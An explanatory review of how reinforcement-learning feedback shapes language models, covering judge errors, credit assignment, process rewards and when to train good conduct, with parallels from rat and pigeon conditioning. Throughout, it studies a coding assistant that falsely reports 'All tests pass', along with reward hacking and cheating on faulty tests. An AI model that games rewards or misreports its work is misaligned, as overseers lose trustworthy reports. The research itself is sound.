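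Judges that reason before they score may give better feedback. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that models trained with such judges also improved according to a larger judge that the researchers treated as the gold standard, while models trained with non-reasoning judges showed severe reward hacking. But the larger judge was also a language model and could have had some of the same weaknesses.

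Models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. When one model judges another's answers, it marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer. Judges therefore overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company.

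Adding judges helps less than their number suggests. If n judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, they provide about as much independent evidence as

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured a correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which makes them worth about 3.5. Three leading models from different companies were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were worth only 1.4. Their majority vote was still right 93% of the time. The weakness lies in the remaining cases, where a unanimous verdict can be wrong. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of items, when independent errors would have produced less than one such item in the whole test.

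### One bad verdict or a whole category

In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) traced how a judge's errors pass to the model it trains. In 814 training runs, models with 7 or 8 billion parameters learned to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned a reward of 1, a rejected answer 0, and "I don't know" 0.5.

When a lenient judge made an isolated error and rewarded a wrong answer, the student memorised it for that question, but only about 9% of the effect carried over to new questions. A strict judge's consistent error spread much further. The judge rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. On new questions, Llama-3.1-8B then refused to name 98% of the former capitals it had known, though it still named present-day ones. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I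 don't know", the model gave 94% of the refused capitals correctly, so it still knew most of them but had stopped answering.

To confirm the cause, the researchers took a more lenient grader and changed only the twelve verdicts by hand. Refusals rose from 5% when the grader accepted all twelve answers to 90% when it rejected them all. The student also refused most of the former capitals that its judge would have accepted. A majority vote of five judges caused nearly the same loss, because the judges tended to reject the same answers. Overall accuracy and refusal rates did not reveal the loss.

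A judge's preference for its own writing is probably a smaller problem. Earlier studies found that models often chose their own answer over a better one. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) replaced the judge's bad answer with another model's bad answer to the same question. Many judges chose that one nearly as often, which suggests that they were simply unsure. For example, Qwen2.5-7B gave its own inferior answers a 37.6% chance of winning, but only 4.9 points remained after correcting for this uncertainty. For Gemma-2-9B, 22.9 of 43.5 points remained, so the bias is real in some models. Other models under-rate their own answers, and *UDA* (2025) reports biases from −38% to +90% on one dataset.

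GRPO removes part of this bias, because every attempt in a group comes from the same student. If a judge adds 0.2 to each attempt's score for its familiar style, the group's mean also rises by 0.2 and the advantages stay the same. But if a judge mistakes vague hints for admissions of failure, it raises the scores of only the attempts with those hints, and subtracting the mean can't remove that error.

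### Choosing a judge for the coding assistant

Yue and Vance also tried training without a judge, rewarding the student for giving the answer that most samples from the untrained model agreed on, or for abstaining when they disagreed. This worked about as well as the answer key on new questions, and the student lost only 9–11% of the former capitals. It would fail badly for the coding assistant, which makes a false claim in 90% of its messages, because the vote would reward and entrench that claim. Majority voting is safe only where the model's usual behaviour is already good. SDPO can correct a usual mistake, but only if the model recognises it after reading the feedback.

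A person or a competent judge model could recognise the false claim from the test log. The person is more likely to keep praising hints after the assistant can do better, which would train the assistant to stop at hints. Comparing messages directly reduces that risk, because even a reviewer with low expectations will prefer a full report to a hint. The judge model is more likely to misjudge a whole kind of message. For example, it might consistently reject honest reports of skipped tests because they look like incomplete work, and the assistant would stop writing them.

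A developer can look for such errors before training by having people write or select a dozen honest messages of each kind and counting how many the judge rejects. In Yue and Vance's experiments, the student lost at most 12% of the category when the judge rejected two or fewer of the twelve correct answers, and 28% to 98% when it rejected seven or more.

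## When within an attempt should feedback arrive?

Accurate feedback can still teach the wrong lesson if the learner can't tell which of its actions the feedback is about. When an animal is rewarded with food, the longer the food takes to arrive, the harder it is for the animal to tell which action earned it.

Learning is possible even when feedback is delayed. In 1990 Lattal and Gleeson showed that untrained rats and pigeons can learn a response when food comes as much as 30 seconds later, with no signal during the delay. In 1992 Wilkenfield and colleagues found that rats learned to press a lever at delays of 4, 8 and 16 seconds.

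A delay usually slows learning, though. An animal keeps acting while it waits, and food strengthens its most recent actions most. Johansen, Killeen and Sagvolden (2007), in *Behavioral variability, elimination of responses, and delay-of-reinforcement gradients*, measured how quickly this influence fades. Their rats faced a wall with 20 holes, and poking a nose into one of them produced water. For each poke, the researchers noted how long before the water it came and whether the rat repeated it in the next interval. The results fitted the curve

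influence = c e^(−λt) + b,

where t is the time from poke to water, c is the extra influence of an immediate reward and b is the level the curve falls to after a long gap. In an ordinary strain of rat, λ was 0.38 per second, so the extra influence halved about every 1.8 seconds. In a hyperactive strain it halved about every 1.1 seconds.

Suppose an ordinary rat has two levers, only one of which produces food. It presses the working lever, waits 16 seconds for food, and happens to press the useless lever two seconds before the food arrives. According to the curve, the working press keeps e^(−6.1), or 0.2%, of the extra influence, while the useless press keeps e^(−0.76), or 47%. The curve can't fully explain how delay affects learning, because Lattal and Gleeson's animals learned at delays where it leaves almost no influence. It comes from rats whose last poke always brought water immediately,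 which may have masked the effect on earlier pokes.

### What a click adds

A trainer who can't deliver food immediately can make a sound at the right moment instead. In *Marking and bridging versus conditioned reinforcement*, Williams (1991) tested what the sound contributes. Four rats had to choose the left or right lever depending on whether they heard noise or saw a light, and food followed a correct choice after 3, 6 or 12 seconds. Once a rat had made ten correct choices in a row, Williams reversed the rule and counted the trials the rat took to learn the new one.

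| Sound during the delay | Trials needed, compared with silence |
|---|---|
| Long tone after correct choices only | 0.31 |
| Short tone after correct choices only | 0.41 |
| Long tone after every choice | 1.05 |
| Short tone after every choice | 0.98 |

A rat can tell that it chose correctly from a tone that follows only correct choices. Because the tone is paired with food, it also becomes a small reward itself, which psychologists call a conditioned reinforcer. Tones that followed every choice didn't help Williams's rats, whether short or long. A short tone of this kind can only make the moment stand out (marking), while a long one can also fill the gap before the food (bridging).

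Marking has worked in other experiments. Edgar (1984), in *Marking in a Visual Operant Discrimination in Pigeons*, describes maze experiments by Lieberman, McIntosh and Thomas in which food came two minutes after a correct choice. Rats learned only if a flash of light, a burst of noise or an experimenter's hand followed every choice, right or wrong. A marker that came 30 seconds after the choice worked less well. Edgar's own pigeons did not benefit from markers in eight experiments but clearly did in three more, where nothing signaled the start of a trial. One of his explanations is that the birds in the first eight were already paying attention to their choices. The same may be true of Williams's rats, since the levers withdrew after each choice.

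In animal training, a click seems to add little when food comes promptly. *Function matters* (Dorey and Cox, 2018) reviewed five studies that compared training with and without a clicker or similar signal, and four found no faster learning. The exception, a study of dwarf goats, also used a second tone for wrong answers. *The click is not the trick* (Gilchrist, Gunter and colleagues, 2021) compared the two methods in puppies learning three new tasks and found the clicker no better than food alone on any of them. *What's in a Click?* (Pfaller-Sadovsky, Hurtado-Parrado and colleagues, 2020) reports a medium-sized benefit from clicker-type training, but the comparison was with no training at all, so it doesn't show whether the click itself helped. A sound is useful when food has to come late, though even then animals can learn without it.

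### Many steps, one score

When a language model is trained, the training program stores every token of a rollout and changes the weights only after the rollout is over. A score that arrives an hour later therefore produces the same update as one that arrives immediately, provided the model hasn't changed in the meantime. For a model, the equivalent of delay is the number of steps that share one score.

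Suppose the coding assistant takes five steps and only the fourth is wrong. It belongs to a group of four attempts, in which one ends in a full report and scores 1, and three make the false claim and score 0. The attempt's advantage is −0.25, and GRPO applies it to every step:

| Step | Advantage from one shared score | Change in the chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Finds the faulty function | −0.25 | 0 |
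| 2. Corrects it | −0.25 | 0 |
| 3. Runs the tests, two of which fail because of an older bug | −0.25 | 0 |
| 4. Writes "All tests pass" | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 5. Lists the edited files correctly | −0.25 | 0 |

The last column shows what an ideal method of credit assignment would do. Let V be the chance of eventually earning the reward from a given point. The credit for step t is then

V(after step t) − V(before step t).

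The assistant's chance of writing a full report starts at 25% and stays there until the fourth step, when it drops to zero. The credits for all the steps add up to the final reward minus the starting chance, or 0 − 0.25, because the values in between cancel, as they do in potential-based shaping. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, describes a method that derives a similar rule, in which the ideal reward for a step is the step's advantage under the best policy for an objective that also encourages variety.

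Giving every step in an attempt the same score is less crude than the table suggests, because the advantages in a group add up to zero. If all four attempts have the same first three steps, word for word, those steps receive +0.75 from the attempt with the full report and −0.25 from each of the three with false claims. In the simplest version of GRPO these cancel exactly, so training changes only what comes after the attempts diverge. The fifth step is still penalized even though it contains no error, because it follows the false claim in every attempt where it appears in that context.

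Long attempts overlap much less. *InT* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) examined where failed attempts at hard mathematics problems first went wrong, and found that more than 60% of the first errors came after the 50th step. A single score shared by every step discourages the correct steps before the error along with the error itself. On olympiad-level problems, over 80% of groups of attempts contained no success at the start of training, so they gave GRPO no training signal.

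Some methods match attempts by shared situations instead of shared text. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) describes one called GiGPO, which groups the moments when different attempts reach an identical state and compares what each did next. For example, it could group coding sessions that took different routes to the same two failing tests. But the comparison still depends on how the attempts ended, so it doesn't help if they all failed.

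A shared score can be especially bad for honesty. Suppose a developer rewards the assistant only for making the tests pass. In a group of four attempts, the assistant succeeds twice and says so, fails once and admits it, and fails once but claims success. The advantages are +0.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. The admission didn't cause the tests to fail, but it gets the same penalty as the false claim. Admissions of failure occur only in failed attempts, so they never earn a positive advantage. The developer could avoid this by scoring the closing message against the test log and applying that score only to that message's tokens.

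### A verdict on every step

Scoring the message separately is a small move from outcome rewards, which judge only the result, toward process rewards, which judge the steps. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, writes the process reward for an attempt of T steps as a sum,

R = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T,

where each r is a score for one step, given what came before it. The judge is usually a language model trained for the purpose, called a process reward model.

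*Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) reports that earlier studies found models that judge steps better than outcome judges at improving reasoning, especially in mathematics. In that comparison, though, the outcome judges were also trained models. A program that runs the tests or checks the answer is a stronger baseline. *VeriGate* (2026) describes outcome rewards as hard to hack when the check is trustworthy, but a model that judges steps can be biased or badly calibrated, and the model in training can learn to exploit it.

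A plain sum of step rewards is easy to exploit. If each correct step earns 0.2, the five-step attempt with the false claim earns 0.8 and an honest one earns 1. The dishonest attempt can earn 1.8 by adding five harmless steps, such as listing the edited files again. This padding would add nothing if each step were rewarded for how much it changed the chance of success, or if the attempt were scored by its worst step.

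Good step scores also take a lot of compute. A developer can estimate how each step changes the chance of success by having the model continue many times from each point in an attempt. With 32 continuations after every step, an attempt of five steps needs 160 extra rollouts and one of 300 steps needs 9,600. A trained judge can score steps without these extra rollouts, but it must first be trained on labelled steps. Yang and colleagues report that one series of judges for mathematics took about three million rollouts to build.

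Training the judge from final results alone brings back the original problem. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) points out that if every step inherits the attempt's result as its label, each gets equal credit, whichever was responsible. If an attempt found the faulty function but later made a false claim, the judge would learn to treat finding the function as a mistake. The paper's remedy is for the judge to learn which steps deserve the credit while learning to score them.

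Judges trained on one kind of task may not work on another. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* cites a benchmark on which trained judges did worse than ordinary language models with suitable instructions when the problems differed from the judges' training data. The paper therefore scores steps with a general-purpose model, without further training, and adds these scores to the advantage each attempt gets from its outcome. A general-purpose model is probably the better starting point for judging conduct too, since most work on step judges has been about mathematics.

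### Correcting the first mistake

Marking a step as wrong doesn't tell the model what to write instead. In foodforthought's forum post, a rater would flag where the reasoning went wrong and then choose a better continuation. Yang and colleagues' method, intervention training or InT, comes close to testing this, with the model itself as the rater:

1. The model attempts a mathematics problem and fails.
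2. The same model compares its attempt with a written solution and identifies the first wrong step.
3. It writes a single replacement for that step. The researchers discard replacements that give away the final answer.
4. It continues from the replacement 32 times. The researchers keep the replacement only if at least one continuation succeeds.
5. They fine-tune the model on its original text up to the error, followed by the replacement, and then train it with GRPO.

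Correcting the first error makes sense because later errors often follow from it. This approach also resembles DAgger, except that the expert is the learner itself with access to the solution.

Before any training, the researchers measured how much the replacements helped Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small language model, on 334 problems that it had failed to solve in 128 tries. They gave it 32 tries from each of several starting points:

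| Where the model continued from | Successful tries | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| The beginning | 0.10% | 40 |
| Just before the first error | 0.07% | 31 |
| Just after the first error | 0.07% | 29 |
| A replacement written without seeing the solution | 0.17% | 47 |
| A replacement written with the solution | 1.56% | 80 |

Knowing where the error was did not help by itself. When the model tried again from just before the error, it did no better than when it started from scratch. It hardly ever found the right step unaided on these problems, though a second try from the right place might often succeed on easier ones. Replacing the wrong step with a better one did help, but writing a good replacement usually required knowledge that the model didn't have during its attempt. A larger model from the same family, which was also given the solution, wrote replacements that led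 to success in 2.87% of tries.

This counts against the first half of the forum post's proposal and supports the second. It also fits Williams's result that a tone after correct choices cut the trials needed by more than half, while a tone after every choice didn't help. Both learners gained from information about what was right, but not from a signal that only marked the moment of choice. The parallel is loose, however, because a rat may forget its choice, which can't happen in a training program.

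After training, these were the average scores on four mathematics tests that the model hadn't trained on, alongside its scores on the training problems:

| Training | New tests | Training problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.1% | 5.5% |
| GRPO alone | 32.0% | 13.5% |
| SFT on the written solutions, then GRPO | 21.2% | 19.1% |
| SFT on the model's rewrites of whole attempts, then GRPO | 28.7% | 23.2% |
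| SFT on single replacements (InT), then GRPO | 34.9% | 28.8% |

Yang and colleagues emphasise a gain of nearly 14 percentage points on one of the four tests, a set of olympiad problems, where the score rose from 11.7% to 25.6%. GRPO alone reached 23.5%, so the replacements account for only about 2 of those points. Across all four tests, the replacements added about 3 points, a modest improvement, and GRPO alone did not have access to the written solutions.

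The comparison with whole rewrites is more interesting, because those also drew on the solutions. They helped a good deal on the training problems but left the model worse on new ones than GRPO alone. InT may have done better because it corrected exactly the step that needed it, or because it changed so little. A replacement was typically under 200 tokens, in attempts that averaged nearly 7,000, so the model trained almost entirely on its own writing. The experiment can't separate the effect of better credit assignment from the benefits of on-policy text. It also didn't include a process reward model, because no good one existed for the Qwen3 models.

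The researchers also tested how much of the corrected attempt to use for fine-tuning. Of 235 problems, the model solved 202 at least once when trained on the text up to and including the replacement. When they left out the text before the replacement, it solved 162, perhaps because it made different mistakes before reaching the point where the replacement applied. When they added the successful continuation, it solved 111. They suggest that copying a complete solution makes the model less likely to explore alternatives.

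### Finding the wrong step in a dishonest message

InT needs a solution to compare an attempt with, and questions of conduct seldom have one. For the coding assistant, the test log can serve as that solution. A judge could compare the closing message with the log, find the first false sentence, and replace "All tests pass" with a sentence that names the two failures. Training would stop at that sentence and leave the assistant to work out the rest of the message. Unlike in mathematics, the judge doesn't have to discover the right sentence, because the log already contains everything it has to mention.

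Deciding which step was the first wrong one is harder. Before writing the closing message, the assistant may have reasoned that the user wants to close the ticket today and won't look at the log. If the judge corrects only the message, fine-tuning on the text before it also reinforces that reasoning. A developer could leave the reasoning out of the fine-tuning, but in Yang and colleagues' experiment, leaving out the earlier text made the corrections less effective.

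Correcting the reasoning as well has a different drawback, because rewarding a model for how its visible reasoning looks can make that reasoning a less truthful record of how it reached its answer. For an assistant that already hides failures, it seems better to score the message against the log, leave the reasoning unscored, and discard any correction that follows text in which the model already plans the deception. Those discarded attempts would still count in the later GRPO stage, where penalizing a false closing message also lowers the probability of the plan that led to it, even though the plan itself isn't graded.

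## Does feedback early in training count for more?

"Train when young" is first on foodforthought's list of lessons from animal training. Puppies that learn basic obedience early do much better in later, harder training. Adult dogs find the same lessons more difficult, and the results are more brittle. For a language model, foodforthought suggests starting human feedback as soon as the model shows any recognisably good or bad behaviour, repeating it throughout training, and making later updates very slow.

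The post offers two explanations for why young animals are easier to train. The first is that their neural circuits are still relatively unformed. The second, which the post gives more weight, is that mammals evolved to have high plasticity while they depend on their parents. Plasticity then declines as they become independent, which may protect what their parents taught them from being overwritten.

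The first explanation could apply to a model, because a network early in pretraining has few settled habits to compete with a new one. The second has no counterpart in models unless a developer creates one. How easily a model changes depends heavily on its learning rate, which developers can lower during one stage of training and raise again for the next, so early lessons aren't automatically protected from later training.

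In *RL Excursions during Pre-training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to unfinished versions of a model and found that it worked from very early in pretraining. They tested reasoning, though, so their results don't show whether good conduct learned that early would last.

### Why an early lead grows

There is also a mathematical reason to expect early training to matter, and it has nothing to do with young brains. In the simple model of the coding assistant's closing messages, the average push on each message's score was p(r − V). To derive this rule, let zᵢ be the score of action i, usually called its logit, so that the action's probability is

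pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ),

and the average reward is V = Σⱼ pⱼrⱼ. Raising zᵢ slightly increases pᵢ at the rate pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) and decreases every other pⱼ at the rate pᵢpⱼ. The average reward therefore changes at the rate

pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)rᵢ − Σⱼ≠ᵢ pᵢpⱼrⱼ = pᵢ(rᵢ − V).

Gradient ascent changes each logit at this rate. Two actions with the same reward have the same r − V, but the more likely one has a larger p, so its logit rises faster. The model takes that action more often, so it is rewarded for it more often.

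Suppose three actions have probabilities of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6 and rewards of 1, 1 and 0. The average reward is 0.4, which gives these rates:

| Action | Starting probability | Reward | Rate of change of logit | Probability once 99% of attempts earn the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 | 95% |
| Second | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 | 4% |
| Third | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 × (−0.4) = −0.24 | 1% |

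The first action starts three times as likely as the second and ends up 24 times as likely, although the reward never favours it. The second action's probability rises to about 12%, then falls as the first action becomes more likely.

In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) proved that such a lead always grows if both actions earn the highest reward and some other action earns less. Their proof replaces each logit z with v = e^(−z), which changes at the rate −(r − V)/Z, where Z is the sum of e^(zⱼ) over all actions. This rate is the same for any two actions with the same reward, so the difference between their v's stays constant. Since both v's shrink during training, the ratio between them grows. In the example, they start at 3.33 and 10 and end at 0.29 and 6.96.

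This seems to contradict Shenfeld and colleagues' result that an idealised form of reinforcement learning keeps the original mix of equally good answers, but the two results depend on different update rules. Natural gradient ascent measures a step's size by how much it changes the probabilities, and under it each logit rises at a rate equal to its action's reward. The first two actions would then keep their ratio of three to one and end at about 74% and 25%. Real training adjusts shared weights instead of separate logits, so neither rule describes it exactly.

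In *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, Alex Turner and Michael Einhorn propose changing the update rule to subtract the reward that the learner already expects from the action it took. Once the learner predicts that reward correctly, repeating the action teaches it nothing more, so repeated success with one action can raise that action's logit only by a limited amount. With rewards of 1 and 0.5 for two words, their method settles at probabilities of about 63% and 37%, whereas a standard method would keep raising the probability of the first word. Their method also kept a tiny network from settling on one strategy in a repeated game, but the results varied between trials, and the network may have been drifting toward choosing at random.

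### Honest work and hacking in a toy model

Geodesic Research studies alignment before the main stage of reinforcement learning. It argues in *announcing geodesic research* that the field has not yet seriously tested how much a good starting point can achieve. In July 2026 it published toy models that use the same formula for the logits but also account for chance.

The formula describes the average update, but each update in real training uses only a few attempts. Suppose two good behaviours each have a probability of 10% and everything else fails. Among groups of four attempts with at least one success, about 84% contain only one of the two behaviours. Training then makes whichever behaviour appears first more likely to appear in the next group. In Geodesic's simulations, runs that began with two equally likely and equally rewarded actions ended very differently, depending on the first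 few samples. Larger groups and a lower learning rate made the results vary less.

In another simulation, the rewards were unequal. Honest work succeeded on 80% of tasks, so its average reward was 0.8, while hacking always received 1. Training led to hacking when the two were equally likely at the start. If hacking was rare enough at the start, the model learned honest work first, but it still ended up hacking after enough further training.

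The formula shows why. Suppose a model starts with 20% honest work, 2% hacking and 78% failure, so its average reward is 0.18. The logit for honest work rises at 0.2 × 0.62 = 0.124, and the one for hacking at only 0.02 × 0.82 = 0.016. Honest work soon makes up 79% of attempts, and hacking eventually shrinks to about 0.6%. By then the average reward is close to 0.8, so honest work earns almost no more than the average, while each hack still earns 0.2 more. If training continues, hacking overtakes honest work after about 110 times as long as honest work took to reach 79%. Starting with much more honest work than hacking could therefore be enough if the developer stops training in time, but making hacking less rewarding is safer.

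In some runs of Geodesic's simulations with small groups, the model found hacking early by chance and learned it, even from starting points that led to honest work on average.

The group also applied the model to motives. A coding assistant might report failed tests because the user needs to know, or because it expects someone to check the log. If someone always checks during training, both motives are rewarded equally, and whichever starts out stronger gets stronger. Training runs that strengthen different motives look identical until the assistant works where nobody checks.

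### Alice and Bob

Barzdukas and colleagues tested this kind of selection on real language models, using policies they deliberately built in. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small model, on 1,500 answers to multiple-choice questions. Half the answers began "I am Alice" and half began "I am Bob". Each question was labelled A or B. Alice answered questions labelled A correctly and refused those labelled B, and Bob did the reverse. After this fine-tuning, the model answered as Alice about half the time and as Bob the rest.

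The researchers then used reinforcement learning on questions labelled A, rewarding correct answers. The model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on questions labelled A and fell from 40% to zero on those labelled B, although the questions were otherwise the same. When the researchers trained on questions labelled B instead, the model came to answer as Bob. The pattern also appeared in Qwen and Llama models and in a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters.

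Another experiment came closer to testing whether early leads grow. It used three policies, which answered questions labelled with years up to 2024, 2025 or 2026 and refused later ones. They made up 80%, 15% and 5% of the fine-tuning examples, respectively. On questions from 2025, the 2025 and 2026 policies earned the same reward. After reinforcement learning on those questions, the model used the 2025 policy 81% of the time. It would have used that policy 75% of the time if the 2024 policy had disappeared and the other two had kept their ratio of 15 to 5. The result is therefore weak evidence that the 2025 policy's lead grew.

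The lead was also easy to reverse. When the researchers switched to questions from 2026, the model used the 2026 policy 96% of the time. A behaviour that falls behind can recover if it keeps some probability and the reward changes in its favour. But accuracy on questions from 2027 stayed at zero because none of the three policies answered them.

*OPD Before RL* provides an unintended example. One model began with SFT on answers a teacher had written to satisfy a rubric, and another began with a form of on-policy distillation. After both had 600 steps of the same reinforcement learning, a search for phrases that praised the answer or referred to the rubric flagged 75.2% of the first model's answers and 1.7% of the second's. When the judge regraded the flagged answers and ignored such claims, the first model's overall score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, while the second's barely changed. The first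 stage evidently mattered a great deal, though the two starting points differed in more than this habit.

### Alignment data at different stages

Since late 2025, several groups have tested when to introduce training data about good conduct. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with about 1% of the data made up of synthetic documents in which AI systems behaved well in high-stakes situations. Adding these documents reduced misaligned choices on a multiple-choice test from 45% to 9%. Models with and without the documents then received identical further training on good answers and on pairs of better and worse answers. When prompted to behave well, the model trained with the documents still made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained without them.

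The timing made little difference. A model that saw such documents throughout pretraining made misaligned choices in 13.2% of cases after the further training. A model that saw them only in the last 1% of its initial training did so in 15.2% of cases, with about a tenth as many synthetic documents. Each version was trained only once, so the two-point gap could easily be due to chance. Before the further training, the late documents had actually had the larger effect. The experiment supports teaching good conduct before fine-tuning, but gives little support for starting as early as possible.

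In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) varied the starting point more systematically. Their data included examples of refusals and harmful texts rewritten to explain the danger. They introduced this material at the start of pretraining, after 20%, after 60%, or never, and used only safe text until then. With ordinary sampling, the models that received it after 20% or 60% were the safest. After fine-tuning on mathematics, which can weaken safety training, starting at 20% worked best.

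Starting at the beginning of training worked best with a different method of generating text, which drops continuations that the model itself predicts will be harmful. That method depends on the model telling harmful content from safe content, and models that started earlier separated the two more clearly. The researchers suggest that a model may need general knowledge before it can learn more than shallow rules about safety, but they didn't test this explanation.

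The best evidence for early training comes from attempts to remove what a model has learned. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) compares models that learned to reflect on safety during both pretraining and later training with models that learned it only later. Fine-tuning designed to break the habit quickly erased it in the models that learned it only later, while those that started in pretraining resisted better. But the models that started earlier also had more practice, so the benefit may come from repetition as well as timing.

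### When later training wins

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) found that it can take very little to override an earlier lesson. During midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, the researchers trained models on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who choose crews for trading ships. In one version the dispatchers followed a charter of fair rules, and in the other they maximised profit. The models then trained on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice.

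When the motives later conflicted, the largest model followed the charter 90% of the time if its midtraining had included text about the charter. The examples had left open which motive should take priority, and the midtraining had settled it. But when the researchers replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured profit, the figure fell to 13%. The model's answers still showed knowledge of the charter and stated a preference for rules over profit, so an interview would not have revealed the change.

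Reinforcement learning weakened the effect even without contrary examples. In a Gemma model, reading about the charter raised the share of charter-following choices by 34 percentage points over a control model after SFT, but by only 8 points after reinforcement learning. A version that reasoned before answering preferred the charter slightly less after reinforcement learning than before. Correctly following either motive earned full marks on these tasks, so the toy model predicts that the initially stronger one should have gained. One possible reason it didn't is that comparing prices is easier than applying seven clauses, so the model made fewer mistakes and earned slightly more reward when it followed the profit motive.

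Early training can also backfire. Models that learn to cheat on faulty tests sometimes misbehave elsewhere too. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tried to prevent this by first training a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on about 56,000 documents that described such cheating as acceptable because it helps developers find flaws. The model's answers came to reflect this view, even under hostile questioning. But after it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 without the documents. Giving the model an instruction with a similar message during reinforcement learning did prevent the wider misbehaviour.

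OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* examined whether the effects Tice and colleagues found last in larger models trained with much more reinforcement learning. Geodesic's researchers emphasise that differences persisted in multiple-choice tests and chat. Jose and Stastny say the results show that the effects often don't survive later training and don't carry over to more realistic tests. Both accounts could be right if early training changes a model's answers more durably than its actions.

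Models can also learn good conduct late in training and retain it. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for showing beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. Behaviour improved outside the areas used for training, and the gains persisted under adversarial pressure.

These experiments suggest that early training matters less than the forum post claims. It can influence what a model does in situations that later training doesn't cover, and it may make good behaviour harder to remove, but it does little to preserve that behaviour when later training rewards something else. A developer who teaches the coding assistant candour and then trains it on thousands of coding tasks that reward false claims should expect it to lose that candour.

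### The order of near-miss stages

Rewarding near-misses deliberately gives them an early lead. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes what tends to happen when a rare option is better than the one the model has begun to favour. At first, training strengthens the common option and barely changes the rare one. Once the common option dominates, its probability has little room to rise, and occasional successes with the rare option can start to make that option more likely. If training stops too soon, the model still favours the second-best option.

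The same formula for the logits shows what this could mean for the coding assistant. Suppose it starts with the same 90% false claims, 9% vague hints and 1% full reports as before, and the graded judge gives hints 0.4 until the developer stops paying for them. The table gives the time, in arbitrary units, until half the messages are full reports:

| When the developer stops paying for hints | Time until half the messages are full reports |
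|---|---|
| Before training starts | 62 |
| When 77% of messages are hints | 54 |
| When 92% of messages are hints | 78 |
| Never | 103 |

Rewarding hints briefly saves a little training time because the false claim stops being dominant, but rewarding them for too long slows training overall. Hints then become the dominant response, and full reports have to replace them. Full reports still become dominant eventually in this model, but only because training uses the average update. With real samples, they could disappear from the groups before they become common.

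The small saving depends on the training algorithm. Under natural gradient ascent, rewarding hints never speeds up learning the full report, though even rewarding them forever delays it by only about 10%. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that learning to hint makes full reports more likely, which would make a near-miss stage more useful. The result suggests ending the reward for hints once full reports appear often enough for strict rewards to reinforce them, rather than waiting until the assistant has perfected the hint.

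The early stage should also preserve variety. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, tracked how widely models spread their probability over different outputs. Runs that lost this variety early performed significantly worse in the end, while a difference in variety that appeared only in the last steps hardly mattered. Models that kept their variety were also easier to train on a new task afterwards. If an assistant still words its admissions in many ways when the hint stage ends, the next stage has more to select from.

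For the same reason, a developer shouldn't choose a starting model only by how well it behaves before reinforcement learning. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* reports that a model that looks better after training on examples can end up worse after reinforcement learning. The examples may contain correct steps that the model would rarely take on its own. A developer could run a short trial of reinforcement learning on several candidates and compare how quickly their full reports increase.

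If the coding assistant still gives full reports too rarely after the first demonstrations, a short stage could give it credit for hints before the strict rewards begin. Checks on candour should continue through all later coding practice, since even a small share of contrary examples can undo the earlier training.

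## Why do models pick up habits that nobody meant to reward?

Suppose that after training, the coding assistant starts writing "I double-checked this" in most of its closing messages, whether or not it double-checked anything. The rubric doesn't mention double-checking, and the developer never asked for the phrase. The phrase may have appeared by chance in a few early messages that scored well, or the judge may tend to give higher scores to messages that contain it. The assistant may also have been inclined to write it before training, which only brought out that tendency. Psychologists have debated the first and third of these explanations since 1948, using evidence from pigeons.

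### Eight pigeons and a clock

In *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948), Skinner put hungry pigeons in a cage for a few minutes a day. A clock swung a food hopper into reach for five seconds at regular intervals, such as every 15 seconds, whatever the bird was doing. Six of the eight birds developed rituals so distinct that two observers could agree perfectly in counting them. One bird turned counterclockwise two or three times between feedings. Another thrust its head into an upper corner of the cage, a third tossed its head as if lifting an invisible bar, and a fourth made brushing movements toward the floor without touching it. The other two swung their heads and bodies like pendulums. None of these movements had been noticeable before the regular feedings began.

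Skinner explained the rituals as accidents. The bird happens to be doing something when the hopper arrives, and the food makes it more likely to do the same thing again. If the next feeding comes soon, the bird will probably be repeating the movement, and the food will strengthen it further. Feedings a minute apart were much less effective at starting a ritual, because the bird did more in between and often repeated the movement without getting food. But one bird with an established ritual kept it up at a high rate with two minutes between feedings.

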